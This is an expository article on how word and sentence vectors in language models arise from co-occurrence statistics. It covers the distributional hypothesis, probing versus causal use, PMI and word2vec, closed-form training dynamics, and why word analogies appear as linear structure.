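# Distributional word and sentence representations in language models: what interpretability research has and has not explained

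## Words as vectors, and three questions about them

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and processes the word by doing arithmetic on that list. Training on very large amounts of text sets these numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained models, want to know what information about language the numbers carry, how it got there, and what the model does with it. The idea that text alone might yield such information comes from linguistics and is older than language models.

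### The distributional hypothesis

Here are three sentences with an invented word in them:

- The wind turned her tamble inside out.
- He shook the tamble dry and left it by the door.
- It looked like rain, so I took a tamble.

A tamble is an umbrella, or something very like one. A reader can infer this from the neighbouring words (wind, rain, shaking dry) and the memory of another word that often appears beside them, without a definition or a picture. The distributional hypothesis is the more general claim that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings.

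Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the distributional hypothesis to linguists of the 1950s, among them Zellig Harris in the United States and J. R. Firth in Britain. In 1954, Harris compared *oculist*, *eye-doctor* and *lawyer*. *Oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in nearly all the same environments, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some. Harris took the difference in meaning between two words as "corresponding roughly to the amount of difference in their environments", which one can try to measure.

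Firth (1957) wrote the widely quoted line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. He was discussing the word *ass*, which often follows *you silly* and *don't be such an*. Firth called such habitual company collocation. On this view, part of the meaning of *cow* is shown by the fact that people write about milking cows and cows giving milk, but don't write this about tigresses.

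Most papers cite Harris and Firth together, but Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, read both closely and argue that they held different theories. Harris wanted linguistics to look only at how the elements of language combine with one another. Firth treated collocation as one of several layers of meaning and thought a full account also needed the "context of situation", which includes who is speaking, what they are doing, which objects are around, and what effect the words have. A model that learns from text alone gets Harris's kind of context directly, but gets Firth's context of situation only where the text describes it.

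Harris, too, treated meaning and distribution as distinct but correlated, as Mickus (2024) points out in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, words appear in similar contexts because they have similar meanings. Inferring meaning from context is therefore reasoning from effect to cause, and the inference can go wrong. Brunila and LaViolette cite Harris's example of the spoken phrase "bumped into a pole", which can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with a Polish person.

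### Static word vectors

The simplest way to turn the hypothesis into numbers is to count. Choose a window, say four words on either side, go through a large body of text, and record how often each other word falls inside the window around the word of interest. The row of counts is a vector for that word. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia, for four words and a handful of possible neighbours:

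| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Even by eye the fruits go together, though the raw numbers for *cherry* and *strawberry* are far apart because *cherry* has many more recorded neighbours. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine, corrects for that. It looks only at the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

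cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. On the five columns above, the cosine is 0.97 for *cherry* and *strawberry* and 0.02 for *cherry* and *digital*.

A real table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 of them, and most of its cells are zero. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce much shorter vectors, typically a few hundred numbers, in which no single entry stands for a particular neighbour. Both kinds are static word vectors, which means that each word has the same vector in every context. *Mouse*, for example, has one vector that blends the animal and the computer accessory, weighted by how often each appears in the text.

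### Hidden states and sentence vectors

Modern language models go beyond one vector per word because they are trained to predict the next token, which depends on the particular sentence. A token is a word or a piece of one. Most English words are single tokens, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers is split into 27. In an example from the 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, a model given the opening "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, 0.15 to *your* and 0.08 to *that*. The correct answer is the token that comes next in the training text, so nobody has to label nouns, verbs or synonyms. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, or about 0.8 if it was *all* and 2.5 if it was *that*. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers,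 called weights, to lower the penalty.

Predicting words from context is linked fairly directly to the distributional hypothesis. Mickus asks what could fill the gap in "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM". A good predictor must spread its probability over the days of the week and give almost none to *the* or *purple*. It must therefore treat *Monday* and *Thursday* alike in this and many other contexts, simply because they are interchangeable there. Mickus argues that static-vector methods and large language models have versions of the same goal, estimating the probability of a term given its context, and differ mostly in what counts as context.

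The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, begins by looking up a starting vector for each token. That vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so it works much like a static word vector. The row of vectors then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer the vector at every position takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, a step known as attention, and then goes through a further calculation on its own. The vector at a given token after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. From the last layer's hidden state at the last token, h, the model computes its prediction:

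p(t | c) = exp(u_t · h) / Σ_s exp(u_s · h)

where c is the text so far, u_t is a learned output vector for token t, and the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. Whatever the model has gathered from the context must affect h if it is to affect the next word.

The word *mouse* starts with the same vector in "The cat caught the mouse" and "She unplugged the mouse". Its hidden states then differ because the layers mix in *cat* and *caught* in the first sentence and *unplugged* in the second. The first state can therefore move towards those of other animals, and the second towards those of other devices.

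Word order affects where a model can distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates ambiguity with "A mouse ran" and "A mouse broke". Most current language models process text from left to right, and the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The state at *mouse* is therefore the same in both sentences, and a difference can appear only at *ran* and *broke*. Models such as BERT, which learn to fill in gaps using text on both sides, can give *mouse* a different state in each sentence. So "the vector for a word in context" means different things in different models, and the differences a researcher can find depend on which token they examine.

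A sentence of ten tokens has ten hidden states at every layer, but many tasks, such as searching for passages on the same topic, use a single vector for the whole sentence. People can average the hidden states, take the state of one token (often the last) or train a separate model to produce one vector per sentence. Averaging static vectors would give identical results for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", but averaging hidden states can give different results because each state reflects its token's context.

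### Three kinds of information in one sentence

Suppose somebody at dinner asks, "Can you reach the salt?"

Syntactic information concerns how words fit together, regardless of their meaning. In *Can you reach the salt?*, *you* is the subject of *reach*, *the salt* is its object, and *can* comes before the subject because the sentence is a question. Firth composed nonsense such as "She slowly rushed upstairs to the cellar" to show that a sentence can be fully grammatical even when the other kinds of information are missing.

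Semantic information is what the words mean, individually and together. Salt is a seasoning, reaching something involves getting a hand to it, and the whole sentence is a question about whether the listener can reach the salt.

Pragmatic information concerns what the speaker is doing with the sentence in the situation. At the dinner table, the sentence is a request, and a guest who answers "yes" and goes on eating has misunderstood it. If a physiotherapist says it after putting a salt cellar on a high shelf to test a patient's shoulder, the same five words, with the same grammar and literal meaning, are a plain question, and "yes" is a complete answer. The boundaries between the kinds of information are not sharp, because "Can you" introduces requests so regularly in English that the wording carries some of the pragmatic information. But the dinner table and the shoulder test are part of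 the situation, and a model that receives only text can detect them only from the text around the question.

### Decodable, put there by training, used

People say that a model "encodes", "represents" or "knows" syntax. These verbs conflate three separate questions. The first is whether the information is decodable, meaning that someone can predict it from the vector for words or sentences that weren't used to build the predictor. The second is why training put the information there, and the third is whether the model uses it to compute its output.

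An invented model, small enough to understand completely, shows how much the answers can differ. It reads phrases like *the dogs* or *the cat* and chooses between *sleep* and *sleeps*. All the nouns in its vocabulary are regular. Its hidden state consists of two numbers, a and b, which are both +1 after a plural noun and both −1 after a singular noun. The output step gives *sleep* a score of 2a and *sleeps* a score of −2a, and it multiplies b by zero. With these scores as the exponents in the formula above, the probability of *sleep* after *the dogs* is about 98%.

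Grammatical number can be decoded perfectly from either a or b. Setting a to −1 after *the dogs* lowers the probability of *sleep* to about 2%, but setting b to −1 doesn't change it. A researcher who decodes number from b would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model uses b to choose its verb.

Neither experiment shows where the two numbers came from. Training may have produced a because choosing the right verb lowered the penalty. Or a may have arisen to help with something else, such as predicting whether *it* or *they* follows in the next sentence, and only later been used to choose the verb. The value b might be left over from an earlier stage of training, and it might not represent grammatical number at all. Every plural in this vocabulary ends in *-s*, so b could reflect spelling instead, and testing that would require a word like *children*.

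The inference also fails in the other direction. Knowing grammatical number helps a model predict text, but a given model may never learn it, because it is too small or because training stopped too soon. A model can also use information that a simple probe misses. Suppose a and b are two numbers in a noun's vector, and the noun is plural exactly when they have the same sign. No weighted sum of a and b separates plurals from singulars, so a linear probe fails, but a later layer can tell them apart by multiplying a and b.

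Each question therefore needs its own kind of explanation. For decodability, researchers start by training a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the vector. They measure whether it succeeds on new items and show that its success comes from the vector rather than from the probe's own capacity to learn the task. That result still needs explaining. A proper explanation also identifies the layer and the form of the information, such as a direction that separates plurals from singulars, precisely enough to predict where the vector for an unfamiliar noun will fall.

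Explaining why training put the information there requires studying how the model developed. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, the researcher Naomi Saphra warns that it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis without considering a system's development. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, asks in its course notes when a mechanism forms, whether it appears suddenly or gradually, and whether it is a natural solution or a coincidence. The strongest kind of answer would derive the arrangement of the vectors from the statistics of the text and the training objective. It would also have to pass a test in which researchers remove the relevant pattern from the training data and train the model again, which should make the arrangement disappear. The plausible suggestion that plurals must be useful for predicting verbs is only the beginning of such an answer.

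Testing whether a model uses information requires experiments on the running model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later states or the output change as expected. Use is also relative to a task, since a model might use grammatical number for verbs and ignore it for pronouns. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines representation partly by this kind of use, requiring that the system use the information to perform the task in question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the definition to a task makes claims about representation much less general and therefore weaker as explanations. The objection has some force if the aim is a theory of representation. For the narrower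 question of use, the loss of generality seems acceptable, because each experiment provides evidence about the task it tests.

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, and even a clean experimental effect establishes only the first. Flipping a in the toy model proves that the choice of verb depends on a, but not whether a stands for "the noun was plural" or for "write the verb without an *-s*". The difference would show in a larger model that went on to the next sentence. Flipping a might also turn a later *they* into *it* if a carries the number of the noun, but should leave the pronoun unchanged if a is only an instruction about the verb ending.

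## How co-occurrence counts become word vectors

Raw counts are a poor measure of how strongly two words go together, because common words have high counts with almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks brought into language processing in 1990, corrects for this by comparing the observed rate of co-occurrence with the rate that chance would produce:

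PMI(i, j) = log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

P_i is the probability that a randomly chosen word is i, and P_ij is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. Two words of probability 0.1 each would then make up 0.01 of all pairs. If they actually make up 0.02, the ratio of P_ij to P_i P_j is 2, and the PMI, which is the log of that ratio, is log 2, or about 0.69. The PMI is 0 for a pair that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts and about −0.69 for a pair that co-occurs half as often.

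The small Wikipedia table in the previous section shows the effect of the correction. If its twenty cells were the entire corpus, *cherry* and *pie* would have a PMI of 3.0 and *strawberry* and *pie* 2.8, although their counts are 442 and 60. *Information* and *data* have the largest count in the table, 3,982, but their PMI would be only 0.07, because two words that common would co-occur about 3,730 times by chance.

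### The word2vec objective

The word2vec software, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues described in 2013, never computes PMI. It trains vectors on a guessing game. Each pair of nearby words in the text is a real pair. For every real pair the software makes k false ones by keeping the first word and drawing the second at random. Each word i has two vectors, w_i for when it is the word in the centre of the window and c_i for when it is a neighbour. The model's estimate of the probability that a pair is real is

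σ(w_i · c_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_i · c_j))

and training lowers the loss

L = − Σ_real log σ(w_i · c_j) − Σ_false log σ(−w_i · c_j)

The first sum is large when real pairs get low probabilities, and the second is large when false pairs get high ones. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, show that without the false pairs, training could bring the loss to almost zero by giving every word the same long vector. They also suggest a reason for keeping two vectors per word. *Dog* rarely appears near *dog*, so the model should give that pair a low score, but the dot product of a vector with itself can't be negative. They write that they "don't really know" why the method produces good word vectors.

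Later that year they had part of an answer. Consider one pair of words by itself. It turns up among the real pairs at a rate of P_ij and among the false ones at a rate of k P_i P_j. The best estimate the model can make is the share of its appearances that are real, which is P_ij / (P_ij + k P_i P_j). With k = 1, the example pair has a share of 0.02 / 0.03, or two thirds, and σ gives two thirds when the dot product is log 2. That is the pair's PMI. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), proved the general result. If every dot product can take whatever value suits it, the loss is lowest when

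w_i · c_j = PMI(i, j) − log k

Word2vec's unconstrained optimum is the PMI matrix when k = 1, and the same matrix shifted down by a constant when k is larger.

### Far fewer dimensions than words

In practice, the dot products cannot all be set independently. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so their PMI matrix had about 36 billion cells, while word and context vectors of 1,000 numbers each contain fewer than 400 million numbers in total. The dot products of d-dimensional vectors always form a matrix of rank d or less, meaning a sum of at most d matrices in which each cell is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. Training can therefore only produce a low-rank approximation of the PMI matrix. Many such approximations exist, and they differ in which errors they allow.

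The standard method is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the rank-d matrix that approximates the original with the smallest total squared error. SVD can't be applied directly to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) matrix, because a pair that never co-occurs has a PMI of log 0, or minus infinity. The usual fix is positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg defend this on intuitive grounds, arguing that people easily think of things that go with *Canada*, such as *snow*, but struggle to name things that don't.

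When trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, SVD and word2vec did about equally well at matching human ratings of word similarity. On grammatical analogies, such as "*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to what?", word2vec answered up to 63% correctly and SVD at most 45%. A lower loss was not a guide to better vectors either. The uncompressed positive PMI table, after the shift for k, came within 0.0001% of the optimal loss but answered at most 47% of the analogies correctly.

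Levy and Goldberg suspected that weighting explained the difference between word2vec and SVD, since word2vec's loss counts frequent pairs more heavily than rare ones and SVD treats all cells alike. *Riemannian Optimization for Skip-Gram Negative Sampling* (2017) adds that SVD also minimises a different error, and does so on a table whose infinite cells have been replaced by hand. For a decade, nobody had derived the vectors that word2vec produces, although there was an exact answer for vectors that nobody uses.

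### Approximating the loss first

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, reversed the order of the steps. Instead of finding the ideal matrix and then compressing it, they simplified the loss and solved the simpler problem with the limit on dimensions already in place. For a small dot product x,

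log(1 + exp(−x)) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

They call the approximation quartic because x is a product of two vectors, so x² contains fourth powers of their entries. They also gave each word a single vector, used for both roles. After dropping the constant and doubling the rest, one pair contributes this much to the loss at k = 1:

P_ij (x²/4 − x) + P_i P_j (x²/4 + x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of x, which they call M*:

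M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ( ½ (P_ij + P_i P_j) )

The numerator is the pair's observed rate minus the rate expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of the two rates. M* therefore measures relative deviation from independence. For the example pair it is 0.01 / 0.015, or 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. M* always lies between −2 and 2. It is −2 for a pair that never co-occurs, whereas PMI is minus infinity. M* is a rescaled version of the share of real appearances, in which a share of 0 becomes −2, a half becomes 0, and 1 becomes 2. *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA* (Landgraf and Bellay, 2017) had already placed that share at the centre of word2vec's objective.

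The bounds matter because values largest in magnitude have the most influence on a least-squares fit. A pair that co-occurs at one ten-thousandth of the chance rate has a PMI of −9.2, and treating it as zero would add about 180 times as much squared error as doing the same for the example pair. With M*, the ratio is nine. A compressed PMI matrix therefore uses much of its limited capacity to fit word pairs that rarely co-occur. Positive PMI avoids this by discarding all information about pairs that co-occur less often than chance.

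If all pairs carry equal weight, the simplified loss is, up to constants, the sum of (w_i · w_j − M*_ij)² over all pairs. Carl Eckart and Gale Young solved this kind of problem in 1936. The solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that M* multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue, and otherwise leaves unchanged. The best d-dimensional vector for word i is

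w_i = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

where v₁ to v_d are the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d, and v₁(i) is the entry for word i in the first. Rotating all the vectors together gives an equally good solution, because rotation leaves the dot products alone.

Here are some invented values of M* for four words:

| | cherry | sugar | digital | data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
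| cherry | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| sugar | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| digital | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| data | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue is 3, and its eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½), which separates food from computing. With one number per word, *cherry* and *sugar* both get √3 × ½, or 0.87, and the other two get −0.87. The dot products are then 0.75 within a topic and −0.75 across topics. The next eigenvalue is 0.6, and its eigenvector is (½, ½, ½, ½). Adding this second dimension corrects the products across topics to −0.6 and those within a topic to 0.9. *Cherry* and *sugar* still have identical vectors, because only the last two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.2, distinguish the words within each topic, and a two-dimensional model leaves them out.

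The text determines M*, and M* determines the vectors, without any reference to meaning. For the simplified model, this is the strong kind of explanation of why training puts information into the vectors, because it derives their arrangement from the statistics and the objective. It doesn't explain why the leading eigenvectors for English text line up with recognisable topics, which is a separate question about language and the world.

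### One direction at a time

The same mathematics describes how the vectors develop during training. If they start out very small and random, they grow along each eigenvector separately. At first the squared size along an eigenvector grows exponentially, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue λ. It then levels off at λ. It gets about halfway there at time

τ = (1/λ) log(λ / s₀²)

where s₀² is the squared size at the start. With s₀² = 0.0001, the four-word model would learn the contrast between food and computing at about time 3.4, the shared pattern at 14.5, and the differences within each topic at 38. The loss stays nearly flat between these times and drops at each one.

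Stopping training at time 25 would therefore give much the same vectors as fully training a two-dimensional model. Because of this equivalence, Karkada and colleagues treat a comparison of models of different sizes as a record of how one large model learns. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also notes that each increase in the number of dimensions brings in finer patterns of co-occurrence. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives strongest-first learning for a simplified model of next-token prediction, so it isn't unique to word2vec.

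### How close the theory comes to word2vec

Karkada and colleagues trained both word2vec and their simplified version on two billion words of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 dimensions. They also computed vectors from three matrices without training. The analogy column gives the percentage of correct answers on a standard set of questions, such as "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?" The other two columns give rank correlations with human ratings of similarity.

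| Source of the vectors | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M*, factorised directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Positive PMI, factorised | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, factorised | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The similarity ratings barely distinguish word2vec from positive PMI, so only the analogy scores in this table support M*. Two sets of vectors can also get the same score for different reasons. Comparing their main directions is a better test, and those of word2vec and the simplified model match. In both, the words closest to the first direction are personal names, which are typical of biographies. The words closest to the second direction relate to government, and those closest to the third relate to geography. With positive PMI, names take up the first two directions and government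 comes third. Word2vec's eleventh direction, whose nearest words include *combat*, *enemy* and *offensive*, matches the simplified model's tenth. By the hundredth direction, the nearest words share no obvious topic in any of the models.

Building and factorising M* takes about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, and some researchers now do this instead of training a model. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), for example, generates all its empirical word vectors from M*. But researchers can't use such vectors to find where word2vec departs from the theory.

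### Do the assumptions hold?

The least realistic assumption is that all pairs carry equal weight. Two words that each have probability 0.001 and co-occur twice as often as chance have the same PMI and M* as the example pair, but the plain loss gives the example pair 10,000 times the weight. Karkada and colleagues cancel this difference by dividing each pair's weight by P_ij + P_i P_j. Word2vec has a similar but milder effect because it skips many occurrences of very common words and draws its false neighbours from a flattened frequency distribution. For arbitrary weights the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for solving it.

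To see which simplification mattered, they applied each one separately to word2vec, on a different corpus of 41 million words. Replacing the loss with its quartic approximation hardly changed how the directions grew. The clean separation into steps came from the equal weights. In ordinary word2vec the directions mix somewhat as they grow, so it only roughly follows the sharp steps of the simplified model.

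The benchmark results also count against Levy and Goldberg's suspicion about weights. Factorising M* gives every cell equal weight and still scores within two points of word2vec on analogies, which suggests that PMI's unbounded values hurt performance more than equal weighting did. The evidence isn't decisive, because Levy and Goldberg found their widest gap on a different, purely grammatical set of analogies.

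The second assumption, one vector per word, differs from normal practice more than it seems to. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (2017), Mimno and Thompson trained ordinary word2vec on Wikipedia text and found that the word vectors lie in a narrow cone and the context vectors point in almost the opposite direction. The effect grew as they raised the number of false pairs from 1 to 15.

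With a single vector per word, the matrix of dot products has no negative eigenvalues, so the model cannot learn the parts of M* that do. This is harmless in a 200-dimensional model, because M* had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia, far more than the model can learn. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two vectors per word, training learns the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. A word's two vectors have opposite signs along the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. About half of the eigenvalues on Wikipedia are negative.

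It also suggests an explanation for the cone. Training with k false pairs for each real pair subtracts log k from every cell of word2vec's target. Subtracting a constant adds a pattern that is the same for all words and has a negative eigenvalue, so all the word vectors should gain a common component and all the context vectors its opposite. The common component seems to carry little meaning. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the average vector, the correlation with the MEN ratings rose from 0.556 to 0.575. But the main comparison by Karkada and colleagues used k = 1, which makes the shift zero, while word2vec's developers recommend a k of about 5 for large corpora.

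The 2026 derivation has to assume that the context vectors start out as a rotated copy of the word vectors. Otherwise, one could stretch all the word vectors along some axis and shrink the context vectors to match. This would change the distances between words without changing any dot product, and therefore without changing the loss.

The assumption of small initial weights is the least troubling of the three. It matters for the order of learning, but the formula for the final vectors doesn't depend on it. The derivation for random starting vectors drops terms that become negligible as those starting vectors get smaller, and Karkada and colleagues leave a fully rigorous version to later work. Their experiments used word2vec's standard, larger starting values and small random batches of text, and the growth of each direction still matched the predicted curve well.

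### Latent semantic analysis and GloVe

Factorising a table of counts is older than word2vec. Latent semantic analysis (1990) applies SVD to a table of how often each term occurs in each document. Terms that appear in the same documents end up with similar vectors, even if they never occur within the same window.

GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, uses windows as word2vec does but fits the logarithm of the counts directly. With n_ij for the number of times i and j co-occur, it minimises

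Σ f(n_ij) (w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j − log n_ij)²

The learned numbers b_i and b_j can account for the overall frequencies of the two words, and the dot product then fits a quantity close to PMI. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) writes word2vec's objective in nearly the same form, as a weighted least-squares fit to shifted PMI.

The weights differ, though. The function f is zero when n_ij is zero, so GloVe leaves out exactly those pairs that M* scores at −2. It also gives a single co-occurrence of two very common words the same weight as a single co-occurrence of two rare ones. Landgraf and Bellay consider this a weakness, because a single co-occurrence is far below what chance predicts for two common words, and so is much better evidence that they tend not to occur together. Mimno and Thompson found no opposing cones in GloVe, whose word and context vectors are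 close to noisy copies of each other. In that respect GloVe fits the assumption of one vector per word better than word2vec does, but Karkada and colleagues did not compare their vectors with GloVe's.

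## Why relations between words appear as straight lines, circles and maps

Relations between words often appear as geometric shapes among their vectors. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that if you take the vector for *king*, subtract the one for *man* and add the one for *woman*, the nearest remaining word is often *queen*. The step from *man* to *woman* is roughly the same as the step from *king* to *queen*, so the four words form a parallelogram. Other groups of words form curves. The months lie on a circle in calendar order, and the years from 1700 to 2020 lie along a bent line. Word2vec's training objective contains nothing about parallelograms or curves. Pennington, Socher and Manning designed GloVe so that differences between vectors would capture meaning, and derived its objective from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. But both methods learn only from co-occurrence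 statistics, so the shapes must reflect some regularity in how often words occur together.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose such a regularity for analogies. They borrow an idea from psychology, where researchers describe a word's meaning by a list of features. In their model, each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, written as +1 or −1. Every combination of attributes belongs to some word, so the vocabulary has 2^d words. The crucial premise is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values of each attribute are equally common, this gives

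P_ij / (P_i P_j) = (1 + s₁ a₁(i) a₁(j)) × … × (1 + s_d a_d(i) a_d(j))

where a_k(i) is attribute k of word i, and s_k is a strength between 0 and 1. Sharing attribute k multiplies a pair's co-occurrence by 1 + s_k, and differing in it multiplies it by 1 − s_k. Suppose that royal has a strength of 0.5 and male a strength of 0.2. *King* and *queen* share the first and differ in the second, so they co-occur at 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the chance rate. For *king* and *woman*, which differ in both, the figure is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

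The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Because a_k(i) a_k(j) can only be +1 or −1, each term of the sum has only two possible values, and a constant plus a multiple of a_k(i) a_k(j) matches both exactly:

PMI(i, j) = δ + γ₁ a₁(i) a₁(j) + … + γ_d a_d(i) a_d(j), with γ_k = ½ log((1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k))

Apart from the constant δ, this is a dot product. The vectors that produce it have one coordinate per attribute, √γ_k a_k(i), and perhaps one more that is the same for every word. They are therefore affine in the attributes, meaning that each vector is a fixed starting point plus a fixed step for every attribute. With the strengths above, the four words have these vectors:

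- *king*: (0.74, 0.45)
- *queen*: (0.74, −0.45)
- *man*: (−0.74, 0.45)
- *woman*: (−0.74, −0.45)

Subtracting *man* from *king* leaves (1.48, 0), and adding that to *woman* gives exactly *queen*. The equality holds for any strengths, and also when one value of an attribute is rarer than the other.

### The product of two attributes

The logarithm matters here. Suppose someone factorises the ratio P_ij / (P_i P_j) itself. With two attributes, multiplying out the brackets gives

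1 + s₁ a₁(i) a₁(j) + s₂ a₂(i) a₂(j) + s₁s₂ a₁(i)a₂(i) a₁(j)a₂(j)

The last term adds a coordinate for the product of the two attributes. Before scaling by the strengths, the coordinates are:

| | royal | male | royal × male |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| queen | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| man | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| woman | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| king − man + woman | 1 | −1 | 3 |

On the product coordinate, the arithmetic gives 3, but *queen* is at −1. After scaling, the result is nearest to *king*, the word the calculation started from, at a distance of 1.10, compared with 1.26 for *queen*.

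Shorter vectors can avoid this. The product has a strength of only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it comes after both attributes in the order of eigenvalues, and a model with few enough dimensions leaves it out. But if a third attribute has a strength of 0.05, the product comes before it, and no number of dimensions includes all three attributes without the product. Korchinski and colleagues found that the raw ratio gives good analogies only when the strengths are small and nearly equal, while the logarithm gives perfect ones once there are d dimensions. The logarithm also did better than the raw ratio on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

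They had to add 0.01 to the ratio before taking the logarithm because some pairs never co-occur. The benchmark scores in the previous section showed that PMI gives poor vectors without such a correction. The bounded quantity M* from that section avoids the problem and stays close to additive. Karkada and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on symmetry, show that PMI equals M* + M*³/12 plus smaller terms. In the example, PMI and M* are both 0.182 to three decimal places for *king* and *queen*. For *king* and *woman*, PMI is −0.92 and M* is −0.86.

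Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes, but the model still works when many combinations are missing. Korchinski and colleagues started with a model of 12 attributes and 4,096 words, kept a random 15% of the words, and added noise to their co-occurrences. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had 12 dimensions, because an attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, while the largest eigenvalue of random noise grows with its square root. With 10,000 words, an attribute with γ = 0.2 has an eigenvalue of about 2,000, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every cell of the matrix reaches only about 200. Very long vectors eventually include some of the noise. The model can also include words like *table*, which are neither male nor female. Giving attributes a third, neutral value keeps the direction between the two poles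 and adds a weaker one that separates neutral words from the rest.

### Earlier theories of analogy

Several earlier theories start from a postulate about ratios. For any neighbouring word x,

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

Taking logarithms gives PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) ≈ PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman). If this holds exactly for every x, the four words' rows in the PMI table form a parallelogram, and so do their vectors if they have enough dimensions to reproduce the table. The postulate doesn't specify how many dimensions are enough, how large the errors are, or which analogies a model learns first.

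In the attribute model, the postulate follows from independence. A male neighbour is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times as likely near *king* as near *queen*, and near *man* as near *woman*. Independence is a strong assumption, though. *Checkmate* presumably occurs much more often near *king* than near *queen*, for reasons unrelated to *man* and *woman*.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, start instead from a story about how text comes about. A "discourse vector" c, which represents the current topic, wanders slowly over the surface of a sphere. At each moment it produces word w with a probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's own vector. They assume that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they spread out evenly with no preferred direction. The sum Z that normalises the probabilities is then nearly the same for every topic, and averaging over the sphere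 gives

log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

Subtracting the first expression for each word from the second leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d. This derives Levy and Goldberg's result for vectors with far fewer dimensions than there are words. Arora and colleagues also point out that earlier explanations of analogies did not account for the error in approximating PMI by a dot product. This error seems to be larger than the difference between the best answer and the runner-up, so it could make the arithmetic give the wrong answer. In their account, the even spread of many vectors over few dimensions limits this error.

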